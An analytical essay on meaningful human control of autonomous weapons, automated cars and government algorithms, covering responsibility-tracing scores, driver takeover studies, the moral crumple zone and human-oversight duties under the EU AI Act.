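In the published example, either a human or the automated system can drive the car. Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2024), in *Meaningful human control and variable autonomy in human-robot teams for firefighting*, explain that the example assumes an inattentive driver who struggles to retake control. Operational control scores 5 and human involvement scores 4, but the other two aspects score 2 each, so the final score is 2 out of 5.

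Santoni de Sio and colleagues keep the highest score on each aspect because other people's weaknesses matter less if one person does perfectly on it. This is reasonable for each aspect separately, but it causes trouble for C and D, the two halves of the tracing condition, because the same person must satisfy both. For simplicity, the invented scores below apply the cascade to one programmer and one commander.

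| Aspect | Programmer | Commander | Highest | Lowest so far |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A. Operational control | 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| B. Human involvement | 4 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| C. Understanding the system | 5 | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| D. Understanding their responsibility | 1 | 5 | 5 | 4 |

The final score is 4 out of 5, although this is the case that is supposed to fail. The calculation combines the programmer's 5 for understanding the system with the commander's 5 for responsibility, as if one person had earned both.

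To fit the condition, the assessor should first take each person's lower score on C and D, and only then pick the best person:

max[min(5, 1), min(1, 5)] = 1

Santoni de Sio and colleagues require at least one agent to have both the expertise and the moral awareness, so this correction fits their account better than the original calculation does.

The original calculation can overstate how well anyone combines C and D. If nobody scores above 2 on one aspect, nobody can score above 2 on both, so the result for the car still stands. But a high score shows only that at least one person has each kind of understanding, and an authority would need every person's scores to find out whether anyone has both.

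Verhagen and colleagues asked five experts on meaningful human control about the cascade. Most found it valuable, and none knew of a better way to quantify tracing. All five preferred separate scores for the four aspects, since a single final score hides information. Separate scores would help an engineer find a weak aspect, but they would not expose the split between the programmer and the commander, because the best score between them is high on every aspect.

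The experts also rejected a pass mark. They thought that the scores were too subjective for one and that designers should aim for the highest score possible. One objected that a threshold is "a way of automating the decision". Their advice is sensible for a design team, but an authority can't penalise a company for scoring 2 if no score counts as a failure. The authority would also have to defend its score in court, where the company could produce an assessor who had given it a 4.

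### Requiring a qualified person by law

A law could instead require whoever deploys a system to name a person who meets the tracing condition, much as some vehicle laws already require a named supervisor. The table breaks that duty into parts an inspector could check.

| The person must be | Evidence an inspector could ask for | What could still be wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Named | An entry in a register for each system | The person has little to do with the system |
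| Trained | A certificate, renewed after major updates | The course covered normal use but not failures |
| Informed | Proof that the maker supplied test results and known limits | The person didn't read or understand them |
| Aware of their responsibility | A signed statement and an interview | The person signed it as a formality |
| Able to act | Written authority to refuse or stop use | Superiors punish anyone who uses it |

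A duty to understand an autonomous weapon doesn't by itself give commanders that understanding. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss a proposal that existing NATO targeting procedures are enough to keep autonomous weapons under control. On this view, commanders who follow the procedures will use the weapons only where they behave as intended, and those who don't will be culpable. The reply is that the procedures require commanders to assess matters such as whether an enemy could tamper with the software, and ordering them to do this doesn't make them able to. Commanders may also feel less responsible as they come to depend on computers, however strict their legal duty.

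Training is a remedy only if someone provides it and it works. Santoni de Sio and colleagues report a discussion with 11 Dutch driving examiners, who said that nobody is, or feels, responsible for ensuring that drivers understand the assistance features in their cars. The examiners disagreed about whether driver training should cover automated driving at all. Some doubted that people can learn to monitor such a system, and thought that responsibility shouldn't lie with the driver. Others would let drivers learn from experience, which leaves open who is responsible while they learn.

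Some jobs may be impossible for anyone to do, even with training. *How to ensure control of cooperative vehicle and truck platoons* (Calvert, Mecacci and colleagues, 2021) examines lorries that follow one another closely, with wireless links that let each react almost instantly to the one in front. The leading driver needs to know how the system works, in which conditions it works, and when and how to intervene, which may be achievable with training like an airline pilot's. A driver further back can't see the road ahead directly and has very little time to react, and certification wouldn't solve either problem.

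An inspector can also test understanding directly. One of the experts who spoke to Verhagen and colleagues suggested describing a scenario to the operator, asking what the robot will do, and then running the scenario to check the answer. The result depends heavily on which scenarios are chosen. Suppose a weapon behaves correctly in 45 of 50 scenarios and fails in the other five. A commander who believes it never fails will score 90 per cent without knowing any of its limits. A better test would include about as many failures as successes and report the score for each separately.

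Verhagen and colleagues discuss another measure, for a firefighting robot that is supposed to pass morally sensitive decisions to its operator. Sometimes the robot wrongly treats such a decision as routine and keeps it. The *hit rate* is the share of these errors that the operator corrects, so an operator who corrects 15 out of 20 has a hit rate of 75 per cent. Two of the experts thought unnecessary interventions mattered much less for control, but they matter for a test of understanding, because an operator who took every decision away from the robot would have a hit rate of 100 per cent without being able to tell a sensitive decision from a routine one.

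The tracing condition, as worded, does not require the ability to act, which is the last row of the table. A test engineer might understand a weapon thoroughly and expect some of the blame for its failures, but have no power to keep it out of service. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), which is about software that writes and runs code, observes that organisations often hold an engineer responsible for an incident because the engineer approved the action or happened to be on call. It recommends either giving that person the authority, access, tools and time to prevent such incidents, or moving the responsibility to someone who already has them.

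Without that authority, a law requiring a named person could make matters worse by turning that person into what researchers call a *moral crumple zone*, who takes the blame for failures the wider organisation caused, as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026) finds this especially likely where the human in the loop rubber-stamps decisions, and favours sharing responsibility among several people in a way that others can trace. The tracing condition allows this because it requires at least one person and doesn't excuse anyone else.

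### Could an organisation fill the role?

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require at least one human agent, but later writers are less strict. In their study of lorries, Calvert and colleagues allow that a company, a society or a state might count as a controller, to the extent that it also meets the tracing condition. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* refers to "a responsible human or institution" that understands the system.

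Organisations have some advantages over individuals. The engineer who best understands a weapon may retire years before the army stops using it, but the manufacturer can keep records and train a successor. A company can also pay compensation, change its products and give the victims an explanation. In their analysis of the three crashes, Calvert and colleagues suggest that even the authorities that approve vehicles might be answerable, because they help to decide which designs reach the road.

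The difficulty is deciding what an organisation understands. If it understands whatever any of its members understands, a ministry that employs both the programmers and the commanders would know the weapon's limits through the programmers and its own responsibility through the commanders. The ministry would meet the tracing condition, but the weapon would be just as likely to hit something it shouldn't.

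A legislator could avoid this by placing the duty on the ministry, which would have to ensure that, for as long as the weapon is in use, at least one person with authority over it understands both its limits and their own responsibility. If no such person exists, the ministry is in breach, and an inspector doesn't have to decide which employee to blame. The time requirement matters because the original condition also accepts someone in the system's design history, who may have left long ago. Santoni de Sio and colleagues say there should ideally be more than one such person, which would also keep the ministry from falling into breach if one of them resigned suddenly.

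That person doesn't need to know everything first-hand. The pilot who checks an aircraft relies on mechanics, and a senior officer could similarly rely on engineers and testers. But someone has to make sure the officer learns what the engineers know, including the unwelcome parts. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* suggests a "tracing interview", which could reveal that people operate a system differently from how its design documents describe it. An inspector could use such interviews to find out whether the officer has heard about the problems that worry the engineers.

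### Understanding an opaque system

Often nobody can explain how a neural network reached a particular decision, so it is unclear whether anyone can "understand" a system that depends on one. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) adapts the tracing condition to scientific research, requiring that at least one scientist be able to trace how the item in question works or unfolds, by the standards of their discipline. A law that applied this strict standard to cars and weapons would probably exclude many systems that use large neural networks.

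Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's wording is less demanding because it concerns the system's capabilities and the possible effects of using it. A commander can know how often a weapon makes mistakes, and in what conditions, without knowing how its network distinguishes a tractor from an armoured vehicle. The difference in strictness makes sense, since a scientist wants to explain a result and a commander needs to foresee harm. But the commander's knowledge would still not give the farmer's family an explanation.

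A system's record is also a poor guide to how it will behave in untested conditions. A commander who had carefully studied trials in which every tractor had a cold engine might wrongly trust the weapon on a working farm. Some insight into what the network was responding to would help, but so would knowing that nobody had tested it on a warm tractor.

For an opaque system, a legislator could define understanding as knowing what the tests covered and left out, and how the system performed in them. An inspector could check this by describing ten planned missions to the commander, some outside the tested conditions, and asking which ones the weapon should not be used for.

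## Design properties for control and what driver studies found

The tracking and tracing conditions describe what a well-controlled system is like, but they don't tell an engineer what to build. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, tried to fill this gap with four properties that a design team can aim for:

1. **A moral operational design domain.** The designers define the situations in which the system ought to operate, and the system stays within them.
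2. **Shared representations.** The people and the machine have compatible models of the task, the surroundings and each other's limits.
3. **Ability and authority.** The relevant people can control the system and are allowed to, so they can act on their responsibility.
4. **A link to a responsible human.** An investigator can connect the machine's actions to decisions by people who knew they were responsible.

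### What each property asks for

The moral operational design domain covers where and how a system *ought* to work, as well as where it *can*. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues give the example of a hammer, which people can use as a weapon but ought to use for nails. For a car, the relevant reasons might include avoiding crashes, shortening journeys and giving older people more independence. These reasons can conflict, so designers may need to interview the people affected and hold workshops with them before defining the domain.

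Physical limits are fairly easy to build in. Geofencing can keep a vehicle out of an area, and software on some aircraft blocks commands that would take the plane beyond its safe limits. Moral limits are harder to build in, and Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues accept that they will stay blurred because people disagree about them. An authority could still enforce the parts that designers turn into physical limits. An inspector can test whether a car stays within 20 km/h past a school at closing time, but if the domain only requires the car to respect pedestrians, someone still has to decide what would count as a breach.

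Shared representations matter most when control passes between the driver and the car. If the driver believes the car is steering after the software has handed control back, nobody is steering. An inspector could test for this by asking drivers at random moments who is steering and comparing their answers with the car's log. It is harder to say how much the car's own model should contain. A pedestrian's position and path may be enough, or the car may also need to estimate the person's age and intentions.

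The third property depends on an ordering that Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues take from earlier work by Flemisch and others:

responsibility ≤ authority ≤ ability

People should be responsible only for tasks they have the authority to perform, and should have authority only over tasks they are able to perform. The person watching a film on the motorway has full authority, since they may take the wheel whenever they like. But if the alert comes one second before a collision, they have almost no ability to prevent it, so by this principle they should bear correspondingly little responsibility. The manufacturer could make the driver better able to respond by warning earlier, or legislators could move the responsibility to the manufacturer. This property is probably the most useful of the four for a legislator, because researchers can measure what drivers are able to do.

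The last property has two parts. The *forward link* requires people to be aware of their moral responsibility whenever they make a decision with moral implications, such as a design choice. The *backward link* requires that an investigator can readily identify the human decisions that led to any consequence of the system's actions. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues admit that this may demand more than the original tracing condition, but they think tracing would otherwise be impossible to inspect. The backward link is much easier to enforce because a law can require companies to log their decisions, while the forward link concerns what people had in mind at the time.

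### Systems that change after approval

Calvert (2025), in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, combines ideas from weapons, driving and healthcare into nine principles and a general framework for any autonomous technology. It groups the people and organisations involved by how directly they affect the machine:

- The user and any remote supervisor, who can operate it directly.
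- The designers, manufacturers and trainers, who shape the machine and prepare the user. Calvert also puts the machine's immediate surroundings at this level.
- Government, regulators and society, who set the limits within which everyone else works.

The four properties already apply throughout a system's life, but Calvert says more about how control changes once the system is in use. *Distal updating* is a deliberate change from outside, such as new software or compulsory training. *Proximal updating* is learning through use, by either the machine or the person. Calvert treats both mainly as ways to improve control. This seems optimistic, because a machine that learns on the road may no longer behave as it did in its approval tests, and a driver may learn from many uneventful journeys that there is no need to watch.

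Calvert also adds redundancy (a backup in case control fails), which he says the theory of meaningful human control had left out. The framework would help a legislator list the parties a duty might bind, but it sets no thresholds. Calvert concedes that the tracking condition is harder to capture because the relevant reasons still have to be defined and validated for each system.

One of the backups Calvert mentions is the user. Many cars already depend on this backup, so it matters how well it works.

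### Two ways to share a steering wheel

George, Suryana and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, studied parts of the four properties in an experiment. They put 24 people in a driving simulator with a virtual reality headset and a steering wheel that could push back. The car drove at a fixed 50 km/h along a rural road for about 100 seconds, overtaking slower traffic while other vehicles came the other way. Participants could steer but not accelerate or brake.

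Each participant drove once manually and eight times with automated steering, four times in each of two modes. In *haptic shared control*, the driver and the automation both apply force to the wheel continuously, and their combined force steers the car. In *traded control*, only one of them steers at a time. The automation gave way as soon as the driver's force on the wheel exceeded a set threshold, and began to take over again once the driver had eased off for a second.

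On every automated drive, the car at some point steered towards a motorcyclist without warning and would have hit them if the driver had done nothing. In a silent failure like this, drivers have to detect the problem themselves and have very little time to respond (*From Awareness to Intent*, 2026).

Shared steering produced better results on several measures:

| Measure | Shared steering compared with traded control | p-value |
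| --- | --- | --- |
| Reaction time to the failure | 1.33 standard deviations shorter | below 0.001 |
| Greatest force the driver applied | 0.57 standard deviations lower | below 0.001 |
| Shortest time to collision with the motorcyclist | 0.35 standard deviations longer | 0.03 |

The researchers detected the driver's response differently in each mode, so some of the difference in reaction time may come from the measurement. The other two results don't have this problem and also favour shared steering. The researchers found no clear difference in how smoothly the car moved or how often drivers reversed the steering.

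### What drivers said about their control

After each automated drive, participants rated seven statements from 1 to 10, including "I felt that I had sufficient control over the automated vehicle". George and colleagues had predicted 15 relationships between these ratings and what the drivers did. Only one prediction held: the more the driver and the automation pushed against each other, the less the driver felt that the car understood their intentions.

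Slower reactions went with a stronger feeling of sufficient control (slope 0.24, p = 0.01), the opposite of what George and colleagues had expected. One possible explanation is that drivers who feel in control become complacent and watch less closely. George and colleagues doubt this because drivers reacted faster with shared steering and, in an exploratory comparison, also rated their control higher.

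But their statistical model already allows for the steering mode, so the slope describes what happens when the mode stays the same. These invented figures show how both findings can be true:

| | A faster reaction | A slower reaction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shared steering | 0.6 seconds, rating 7 | 0.8 seconds, rating 8 |
| Traded control | 1.2 seconds, rating 5 | 1.4 seconds, rating 6 |

Drivers react faster and give higher ratings with shared steering, but within each mode, those who react more slowly feel more in control. Complacency is one possible explanation. George and colleagues suggest another, which is that a driver who reacts late has to make a bigger correction and so feels more strongly that they are the one steering.

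The finding is less secure than its p-value suggests. When 15 relationships are tested, there is a good chance that at least one will look significant by accident. A strict correction would require a p-value below about 0.003. The result about opposing forces meets that threshold, with a p-value of 0.001, but the result about reaction time doesn't.

Even so, the study gives regulators good reason to be wary of drivers' own reports. Participants felt better understood when the wheel resisted them less, even though the automation followed a fixed path and didn't adapt to them. A manufacturer could therefore improve its ratings by reducing the wheel's resistance, without making the car any more responsive to what drivers want.

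Ratings for responsibility have a similar weakness. They were fairly high in both modes, but the researchers had told participants to intervene if the car behaved unsafely. The ratings show that people accepted this role, which is relevant to the forward link, but not that they could perform it.

George and colleagues suggest that manufacturers could submit such evaluations as evidence when they apply for approval. That would be reasonable if the authority based its decision on measured performance, such as how often drivers avoid the motorcyclist and by how much. It could use drivers' ratings to find problems, for instance if many said the steering wheel resisted them.

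The sample was small and unrepresentative. Participants were 23 to 36 years old and came from the student and research community at Delft, and many had little experience of automated cars. George and colleagues present the results as preliminary evidence for their method and say the findings don't generalise to other drivers. They also note that nobody faced real danger and neither steering mode was state of the art.

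The design probably made the drivers unusually alert as well. The researchers had warned them that the automation might cause a collision, and on every drive it then put the car on course for one. Someone whose car has worked perfectly for a year might react much more slowly.

### Feeling safe when the car gets it wrong

Older interviews with people who used automation on real roads gave similar results. In *User Perception of Partially Automated Driving Systems*, Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues (2024) analysed interviews with 99 users of Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" Beta. They searched the transcripts for passages that mentioned both a driving task and a feeling of safety or trust, and judged whether the car had done what the driver wanted. The table shows their combined counts for accelerating, braking, changing lanes and keeping in lane.

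| What the driver reported | The car did what the driver wanted | The car did not |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Feeling safe | 41 | 13 |
| Feeling unsafe | 0 | 37 |
| Trust | 22 | 2 |
| Lack of trust | 1 | 9 |

Whenever drivers felt unsafe, the car had failed to do what they wanted. But they also felt safe in 13 of the 50 passages about safety in which the car had failed them. A report of feeling unsafe is therefore much better evidence that the car failed than a report of feeling safe is that it worked. An authority that collected only average satisfaction scores would miss this difference.

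Some of these drivers felt safe because they were ready to step in, and their confidence may have been justified. One kept a foot near the accelerator in case the car braked suddenly, and another braked manually when the car approached a stop sign too fast. Others assumed that the car's decisions were better than their own, including one who saw it choose a lane that looked no faster but turned out to be faster. This could lead to over-reliance, because a driver who has learned to trust surprising manoeuvres may hesitate to intervene when one is a mistake.

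The researchers used social media to recruit users who had chosen to try experimental software, so these users were probably more enthusiastic than most drivers. The researchers counted passages rather than people, and their keyword search will have missed some passages. They also had no data from the cars, so they relied on the drivers' accounts of what happened.

### How long a takeover takes

In most takeover studies, drivers receive a request to take control. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviews 100 articles on the subject and defines takeover time as the interval between the request and the driver's first conscious input. Researchers usually detect that input when the steering wheel turns by more than 2 degrees or the brake pedal moves by more than 10 per cent.

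An earlier analysis of 520 cases, which Liang and colleagues cite, found an average takeover time of 2.72 seconds, but the averages in individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. In a separate set of 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers, the averages ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds. Results from simulators can therefore differ considerably from those in real cars.

An average is a poor basis for a rule because a minority of drivers take far longer than the rest. Suppose 90 drivers out of 100 take over in 2 seconds and the other 10 need 9 seconds. The average is 2.7 seconds. A car that gave everyone 7 seconds, a common choice in experiments, would allow more than twice the average, yet one driver in ten would not have enough time. A legislator would do better to require enough time for a stated share of drivers, such as 99 per cent, and to specify which drivers and conditions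 the manufacturer must test.

Quick reactions don't guarantee understanding, either. In a 2016 experiment that Liang and colleagues tabulate, a phone conversation changed average takeover times by less than 0.4 seconds, while heavy traffic added about a second. Phone conversations may still matter, because a driver can grab the wheel promptly without knowing what is happening on the road. Another study found that drivers given 7 seconds still understood the situation poorly.

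The studies that Liang and colleagues compare recommend warning times of 5 to 15 seconds. Drivers in those studies took about 2.65 seconds on average to respond, and the recommended time left a further 6 seconds to deal with the situation. Drivers may treat much longer warnings as false alarms. Liang and colleagues therefore favour a warning time that adapts to the driver and the traffic. This makes sense for safety, but an inspector would then have to check the car's predictions about its driver as well as the warning time. A fixed legal minimum, with longer warnings where the car predicts a slow response, would be easier to enforce.

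### The seconds after the driver takes over

Drivers of Level 2 cars often take over without being asked to. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers on real roads. They examined 6,206 in which the driver was keeping in lane or following another car, leaving out planned turns and lane changes.

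The researchers measured danger by *time to collision*, which is the gap to the vehicle ahead divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. In 2,031 cases, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the assistance switched off. In 78.5 per cent of these, the time to collision fell lower in the next five seconds than it had been at any point in the previous five. When drivers braked, the average time to collision was lowest about 1.2 seconds after the switch-off.

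This happens partly because light braking isn't enough to restore the margin. Suppose the gap is 20 metres and is closing at 5 metres per second, so the time to collision is 4 seconds. It starts to rise only if the car slows, relative to the one ahead, by more than the closing speed squared divided by the gap:

5² ÷ 20 = 1.25 metres per second squared

A driver who first brakes at half that rate has responded, but the time to collision keeps falling until they press harder.

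These figures show that a takeover isn't complete when the automation switches off. A rule that made the driver solely responsible from that instant would often transfer responsibility while the danger was still increasing. Wang and Zhou recommend that safety systems keep assessing collision risk while the driver's braking builds up. The figures don't show that the drivers made things worse, because people tend to take over when danger is already growing, and nobody knows what the assistance would have done if left on.

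The data set contains only takeovers, so it can't show how often drivers failed to notice that they needed to take over. It also doesn't measure attention. In their analysis of three crashes, Calvert and colleagues summarised research from before 2020 which found that people who only monitor a system become less aware of what is happening and react more slowly. This results from how human attention works, so it affects conscientious drivers too.

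Automation can also leave drivers with the harder parts of the job. Heikoop, Hagenzieker and colleagues (2019), in *Human behaviour with automated driving systems*, counted what European training standards and traffic rules require of a newly qualified driver. They estimated that moving from manual driving to Level 2 cuts the skills needed from 128 to 114 and the rules from 254 to 250, but raises the behaviours needed for unfamiliar situations from 65 to 81. The counts are crude, because they give checking the tyre pressure the same weight as steering, but they suggest that a Level 2 driver needs almost everything a manual driver needs and gets less practice at some of it.

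### The moral crumple zone

A law that holds such a driver responsible for every failure may blame someone who could have done little to prevent it. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) studied well-known accidents involving automated systems and their media coverage. She found that people may wrongly hold a human responsible who had only limited control over the system. According to a summary published by EPIC, a moral crumple zone protects the technological system at the expense of the nearest human operator, whereas a car's crumple zone protects the driver. Operators can end up in this role by accident or by design.

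The 2018 crash in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona tests the idea well. The car detected her in time, but according to Calvert and colleagues its software classed her as an anomaly and ignored her. It determined that the car needed to brake only 1.3 seconds before impact, and Uber had disabled emergency braking. Uber had not designed the system to sound an alarm at that point, and even if it had, the driver would have had less than half the average takeover time that Liang and colleagues report.

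Prosecutors said in 2019 that they had found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. The operator was charged with negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty in 2023 to the lesser offence of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

The operator deserved some of the blame. Her job was to watch the road, she was distracted, and an attentive person might have seen the pedestrian well before the last 1.3 seconds. But Uber, not the operator, controlled whether the car could brake in an emergency or warn her. The criminal law punished her failure but not the design decisions, which still fits Elish's idea.

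The ordering of ability, authority and responsibility suggests a rule for such cases. Before a company relies on a person to catch a machine's failures, it should have to show, by testing ordinary people over a full working shift, that people can catch enough of those failures. If it can't, it should remain responsible for the failures the person misses.

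## Can a broadly worded control duty be enforced?

A company that has to show that people can catch "enough" of a machine's failures will want to know how many that is. Meaningful human control in general has the same problem. Liu and Xu say its meaning and scope are still too unclear for legislators to use it directly. But courts manage to apply many laws with wording as open as "enough", including the duty to drive with due care.

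### Rules and standards

Legal theorists distinguish between rules and standards. A *rule* fixes in advance what counts as a breach, so a court mostly has to establish the facts. A *standard*, such as "reasonable care", leaves part of that decision to whoever hears the case. (A *technical standard*, which specifies how engineers should build or test something, is different and may contain very exact rules.) *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) explains that rules make decisions consistent and predictable, while standards leave room for the circumstances of each case.

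Two decisions of the US Supreme Court about railway crossings illustrate the difference. In 1927 the court held that a driver who can't otherwise be sure that no train is near must stop and get out to look. This turned reasonable care into something close to a rule. In 1934 the court backed away from that requirement, because a train may arrive while the driver is walking back to the vehicle, and stopping at the crossing may itself be dangerous. It left juries to decide what a careful driver would do at a particular crossing.

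Rules suit situations that recur in much the same form, because legislators can decide once what the law requires and everyone can look it up, while standards suit situations that vary or have not yet arisen. On this view, a vague duty of human control can still be enforced. A legislator could require "effective" control and let courts and regulators work out what that means for hospital software or driverless lorries. Green accepts that an undefined term like "meaningful" oversight could be appropriate for this reason, provided that at least some of the forms of oversight it covers improve decisions.

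The weakness of this argument is that someone has to work out what the duty requires in practice. Very few judges know what it is like to review 400 software recommendations in a week. They would need earlier cases for comparison, an expert body that can describe good practice, and records of what the reviewer saw and did. Without these, each company decides what the duty means, and a regulator that fines a company will struggle to explain what the company should have done instead.

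### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act is a good test because it imposes a broad duty of human oversight for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that employers use to select job applicants. It won't directly govern weapons or cars, since the Act exempts systems for exclusively military use and leaves vehicles mainly to vehicle legislation.

The duty falls mainly on the *provider*, roughly the company that puts the system on the market. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider can build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the *deployer* (the organisation that uses the system) to carry out, or do both. *Article 26* sets out the deployer's own duties.

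| Duty | Who must fulfil it | How exact it is |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Design the system so that people can "effectively" oversee it | Provider | Open |
| Enable overseers to understand its capacities and limits, "as appropriate and proportionate" | Provider | Open |
| Enable overseers to override the output and stop the system safely | Provider | Fairly exact, since an inspector can try the controls |
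| Choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support | Deployer | Open |
| Keep the system's logs | Deployer | At least six months, or longer if the purpose calls for it |

An inspector could quickly check the stop button and the logs. The open terms matter more, because they cover whether the person at the button knows when to press it. Article 14 also requires only that the system *enable* people to understand its limits and stay aware that they may rely on it too much. A provider might comply by supplying a clear manual, even if nobody reads it, although the deployer would then have trouble showing that its staff were competent.

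Neither article places these duties on the human overseer. An authority is therefore less likely to punish a junior employee for failing at a job that nobody could do, though an employer might still blame that employee.

One requirement in Article 14 is much more exact. When a system identifies people at a distance, for instance by their faces, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Suppose each reviewer wrongly confirms 20 per cent of false matches. If their mistakes are independent, both will confirm only 4 per cent. If the second reviewer always copies the first, the figure is still 20 per cent, so the safeguard depends on the reviewers working separately. National or EU lawmakers can also waive the requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate, though a mistake in these settings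 can lead to someone being detained.

### Technical standards and the delay

The EU relies on technical standards for much of the missing detail. On 22 May 2023 the Commission asked two standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write them, according to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*. Once the EU's Official Journal lists such a standard, authorities presume that a company following it complies with the parts of the Act the standard covers.

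The draft on human oversight came out on 7 August 2026 and was open for public comment until 7 October. The contents list of *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), from the German standards institute DIN, includes sections on reaction time, overloaded overseers, and what to do when nobody can intervene in real time. Another section covers testing for automation bias, the tendency to rely too readily on a machine's output. For biometric systems, the list includes sections on keeping reviewers independent and on technical measures to prevent the release of unreviewed identifications.

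These are sensible subjects, and several match the problems researchers found with drivers. But DIN says the document is not specific to any sector and is mainly for organisations that put AI systems on the market or into service, so a hospital or an employer will probably still need to work out how many errors its own reviewers should catch.

The EU postponed Article 14 partly because the technical standards took longer than planned. The article was due to apply to many high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. The Commission proposed the change in November 2025, and the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the date to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. The regulation cites the late arrival of standards, guidance and national authorities as the reason.

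The Act already contained its oversight duty when it entered into force in August 2024, but the EU decided that companies and authorities weren't ready to apply it. This is strong evidence that a standard needs more than good wording. By 19 October 2026, the Official Journal had listed a technical standard on quality management (Ingenieros.es, *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*, 2026), but that is a different subject from oversight.

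The 2026 regulation also limits the duty's reach. If a provider has lawfully sold one unit of a system before the relevant date, it can generally keep selling the same system without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. This gives companies a reason to sell early and avoid significant design changes. For AI in some regulated products, the Commission can limit the oversight requirement where other EU legislation gives equal protection. A separate duty to train staff in AI no longer requires employers to guarantee a particular level of understanding, though overseers of high-risk systems must still be competent.

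Legislators can give an open term some content without waiting for a technical standard, as they did elsewhere in the same regulation. It prohibits certain AI systems that can generate intimate images of people without their consent, unless the systems have "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. The introductory text lists examples, such as content filters and training the system to refuse. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent such images or "sufficiently reduce" their likelihood. "Sufficiently" is still vague, but a company without filters or any other safeguard could hardly claim to comply. Article 14 could include a similar list of examples for common uses.

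It also matters who writes the detail. The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman about how the Commission ensures that standards bodies work transparently and inclusively. The inquiry ended on 25 November 2026 with no finding of maladministration, according to the record published with the reply from the European Commission (2026). Two days later, the Ombudsman still asked for more openness in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (European Ombudsman, 2026). A technical standard that sets the share of errors reviewers may miss also determines how much risk other people have to accept, and those people have a good claim to know who chose the figure and why.

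### Green's objection

Green's objection would apply even to a perfectly worded duty. He surveyed 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by automation, 14 emphasised human discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human involvement without defining it precisely. Green argues that all three approaches assume people can oversee algorithms well, and that the evidence contradicts this assumption.

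If people can't reliably correct a system's mistakes, requiring them to oversee it may do harm, because it makes a faulty system look acceptable. Green cites a 2016 decision of the Wisconsin Supreme Court about COMPAS, software that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again within two years. The court acknowledged that the software was imperfect but allowed judges to consider its scores in sentencing, provided they used their own discretion. If judges don't reliably correct the software's mistakes, this condition gives defendants little protection. It also lets the agency and the software company blame whoever made the final decision.

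Green would therefore make agencies justify using an algorithm at all. An agency would have to show that the algorithm suits the decision and give evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency would need approval before using the algorithm. Some systems would fail this test no matter how many people supervised them.

This criticism applies less to Article 14 than to a law that relies on oversight alone, because Article 14 is one of several requirements for high-risk systems and is aimed particularly at risks that remain after a provider has met the others. But a provider could still be tempted to leave a fault in place and list "human review" as the remedy, so an authority should ask for evidence that reviewers catch that fault.

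### What the experiments show

The experimental evidence mostly supports Green, although much of it is old. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes three findings:

- In 1999, researchers found that flight crews followed automated recommendations they would not have made themselves, and cross-checked less when the automation was present.
- In 2020, dermatologists became less accurate when they saw a wrong answer from an AI system.
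- In another experiment, a model's score did not make people's decisions more accurate, and in some conditions it widened the racial disparity in them.

Observations outside the laboratory are similar. Green reports that police in London trusted live facial recognition too much, judging its matches correct three times as often as they were. American judges often override algorithms that recommend releasing defendants before trial, but typically in harmful ways, such as treating Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. Because overrides can themselves be harmful, simply encouraging people to disagree with algorithms more often wouldn't solve the problem.

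Some evidence points the other way. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, an algorithm estimates how likely a child is to be removed from home because of abuse or neglect. An evaluation cited by Green found that staff overrode many of the algorithm's errors.

To show that human oversight improves decisions, a study has to compare a person who sees an algorithm's advice with the algorithm alone. Suppose that out of 100 cases, a person alone decides 65 correctly, an algorithm alone decides 75, and a person who sees the algorithm's advice decides 70. A study that reported only the rise from 65 to 70 would provide no evidence for human oversight, because the algorithm alone would have decided five more cases correctly than the person with its advice.

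However, a human reviewer may be worth having even if they lower average accuracy. Article 14 aims to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and some errors are far worse than others. For example, a reviewer might wrongly delay ten harmless payments but stop one wrongful eviction. Experiments that count every error equally can fail to measure this benefit.

A more recent paper, *Beyond accuracy* (2026), tested different configurations of one model on a single labelling task and found that oversight depends partly on which outputs reach the reviewers. The experiment was small and didn't observe any reviewers' decisions, but the point is important because reviewers can't correct errors they never see. If, for example, the system sends reviewers 30 per cent of its errors and they catch 80 per cent of those, they catch only 24 per cent of all errors (0.3 × 0.8), but an authority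 that tested only the reviewers would record 80 per cent.

### Could better oversight answer Green?

One reply to Green is that people oversee badly because organisations design their jobs badly. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) calls work design an overlooked part of oversight. It notes that the overseer is usually either an expert in the subject, such as a doctor, or someone trained to detect AI failures. The two might notice different errors, so an employer could reasonably use both. The proposals draw on design workshops and theory, so they still need testing against actual error rates.

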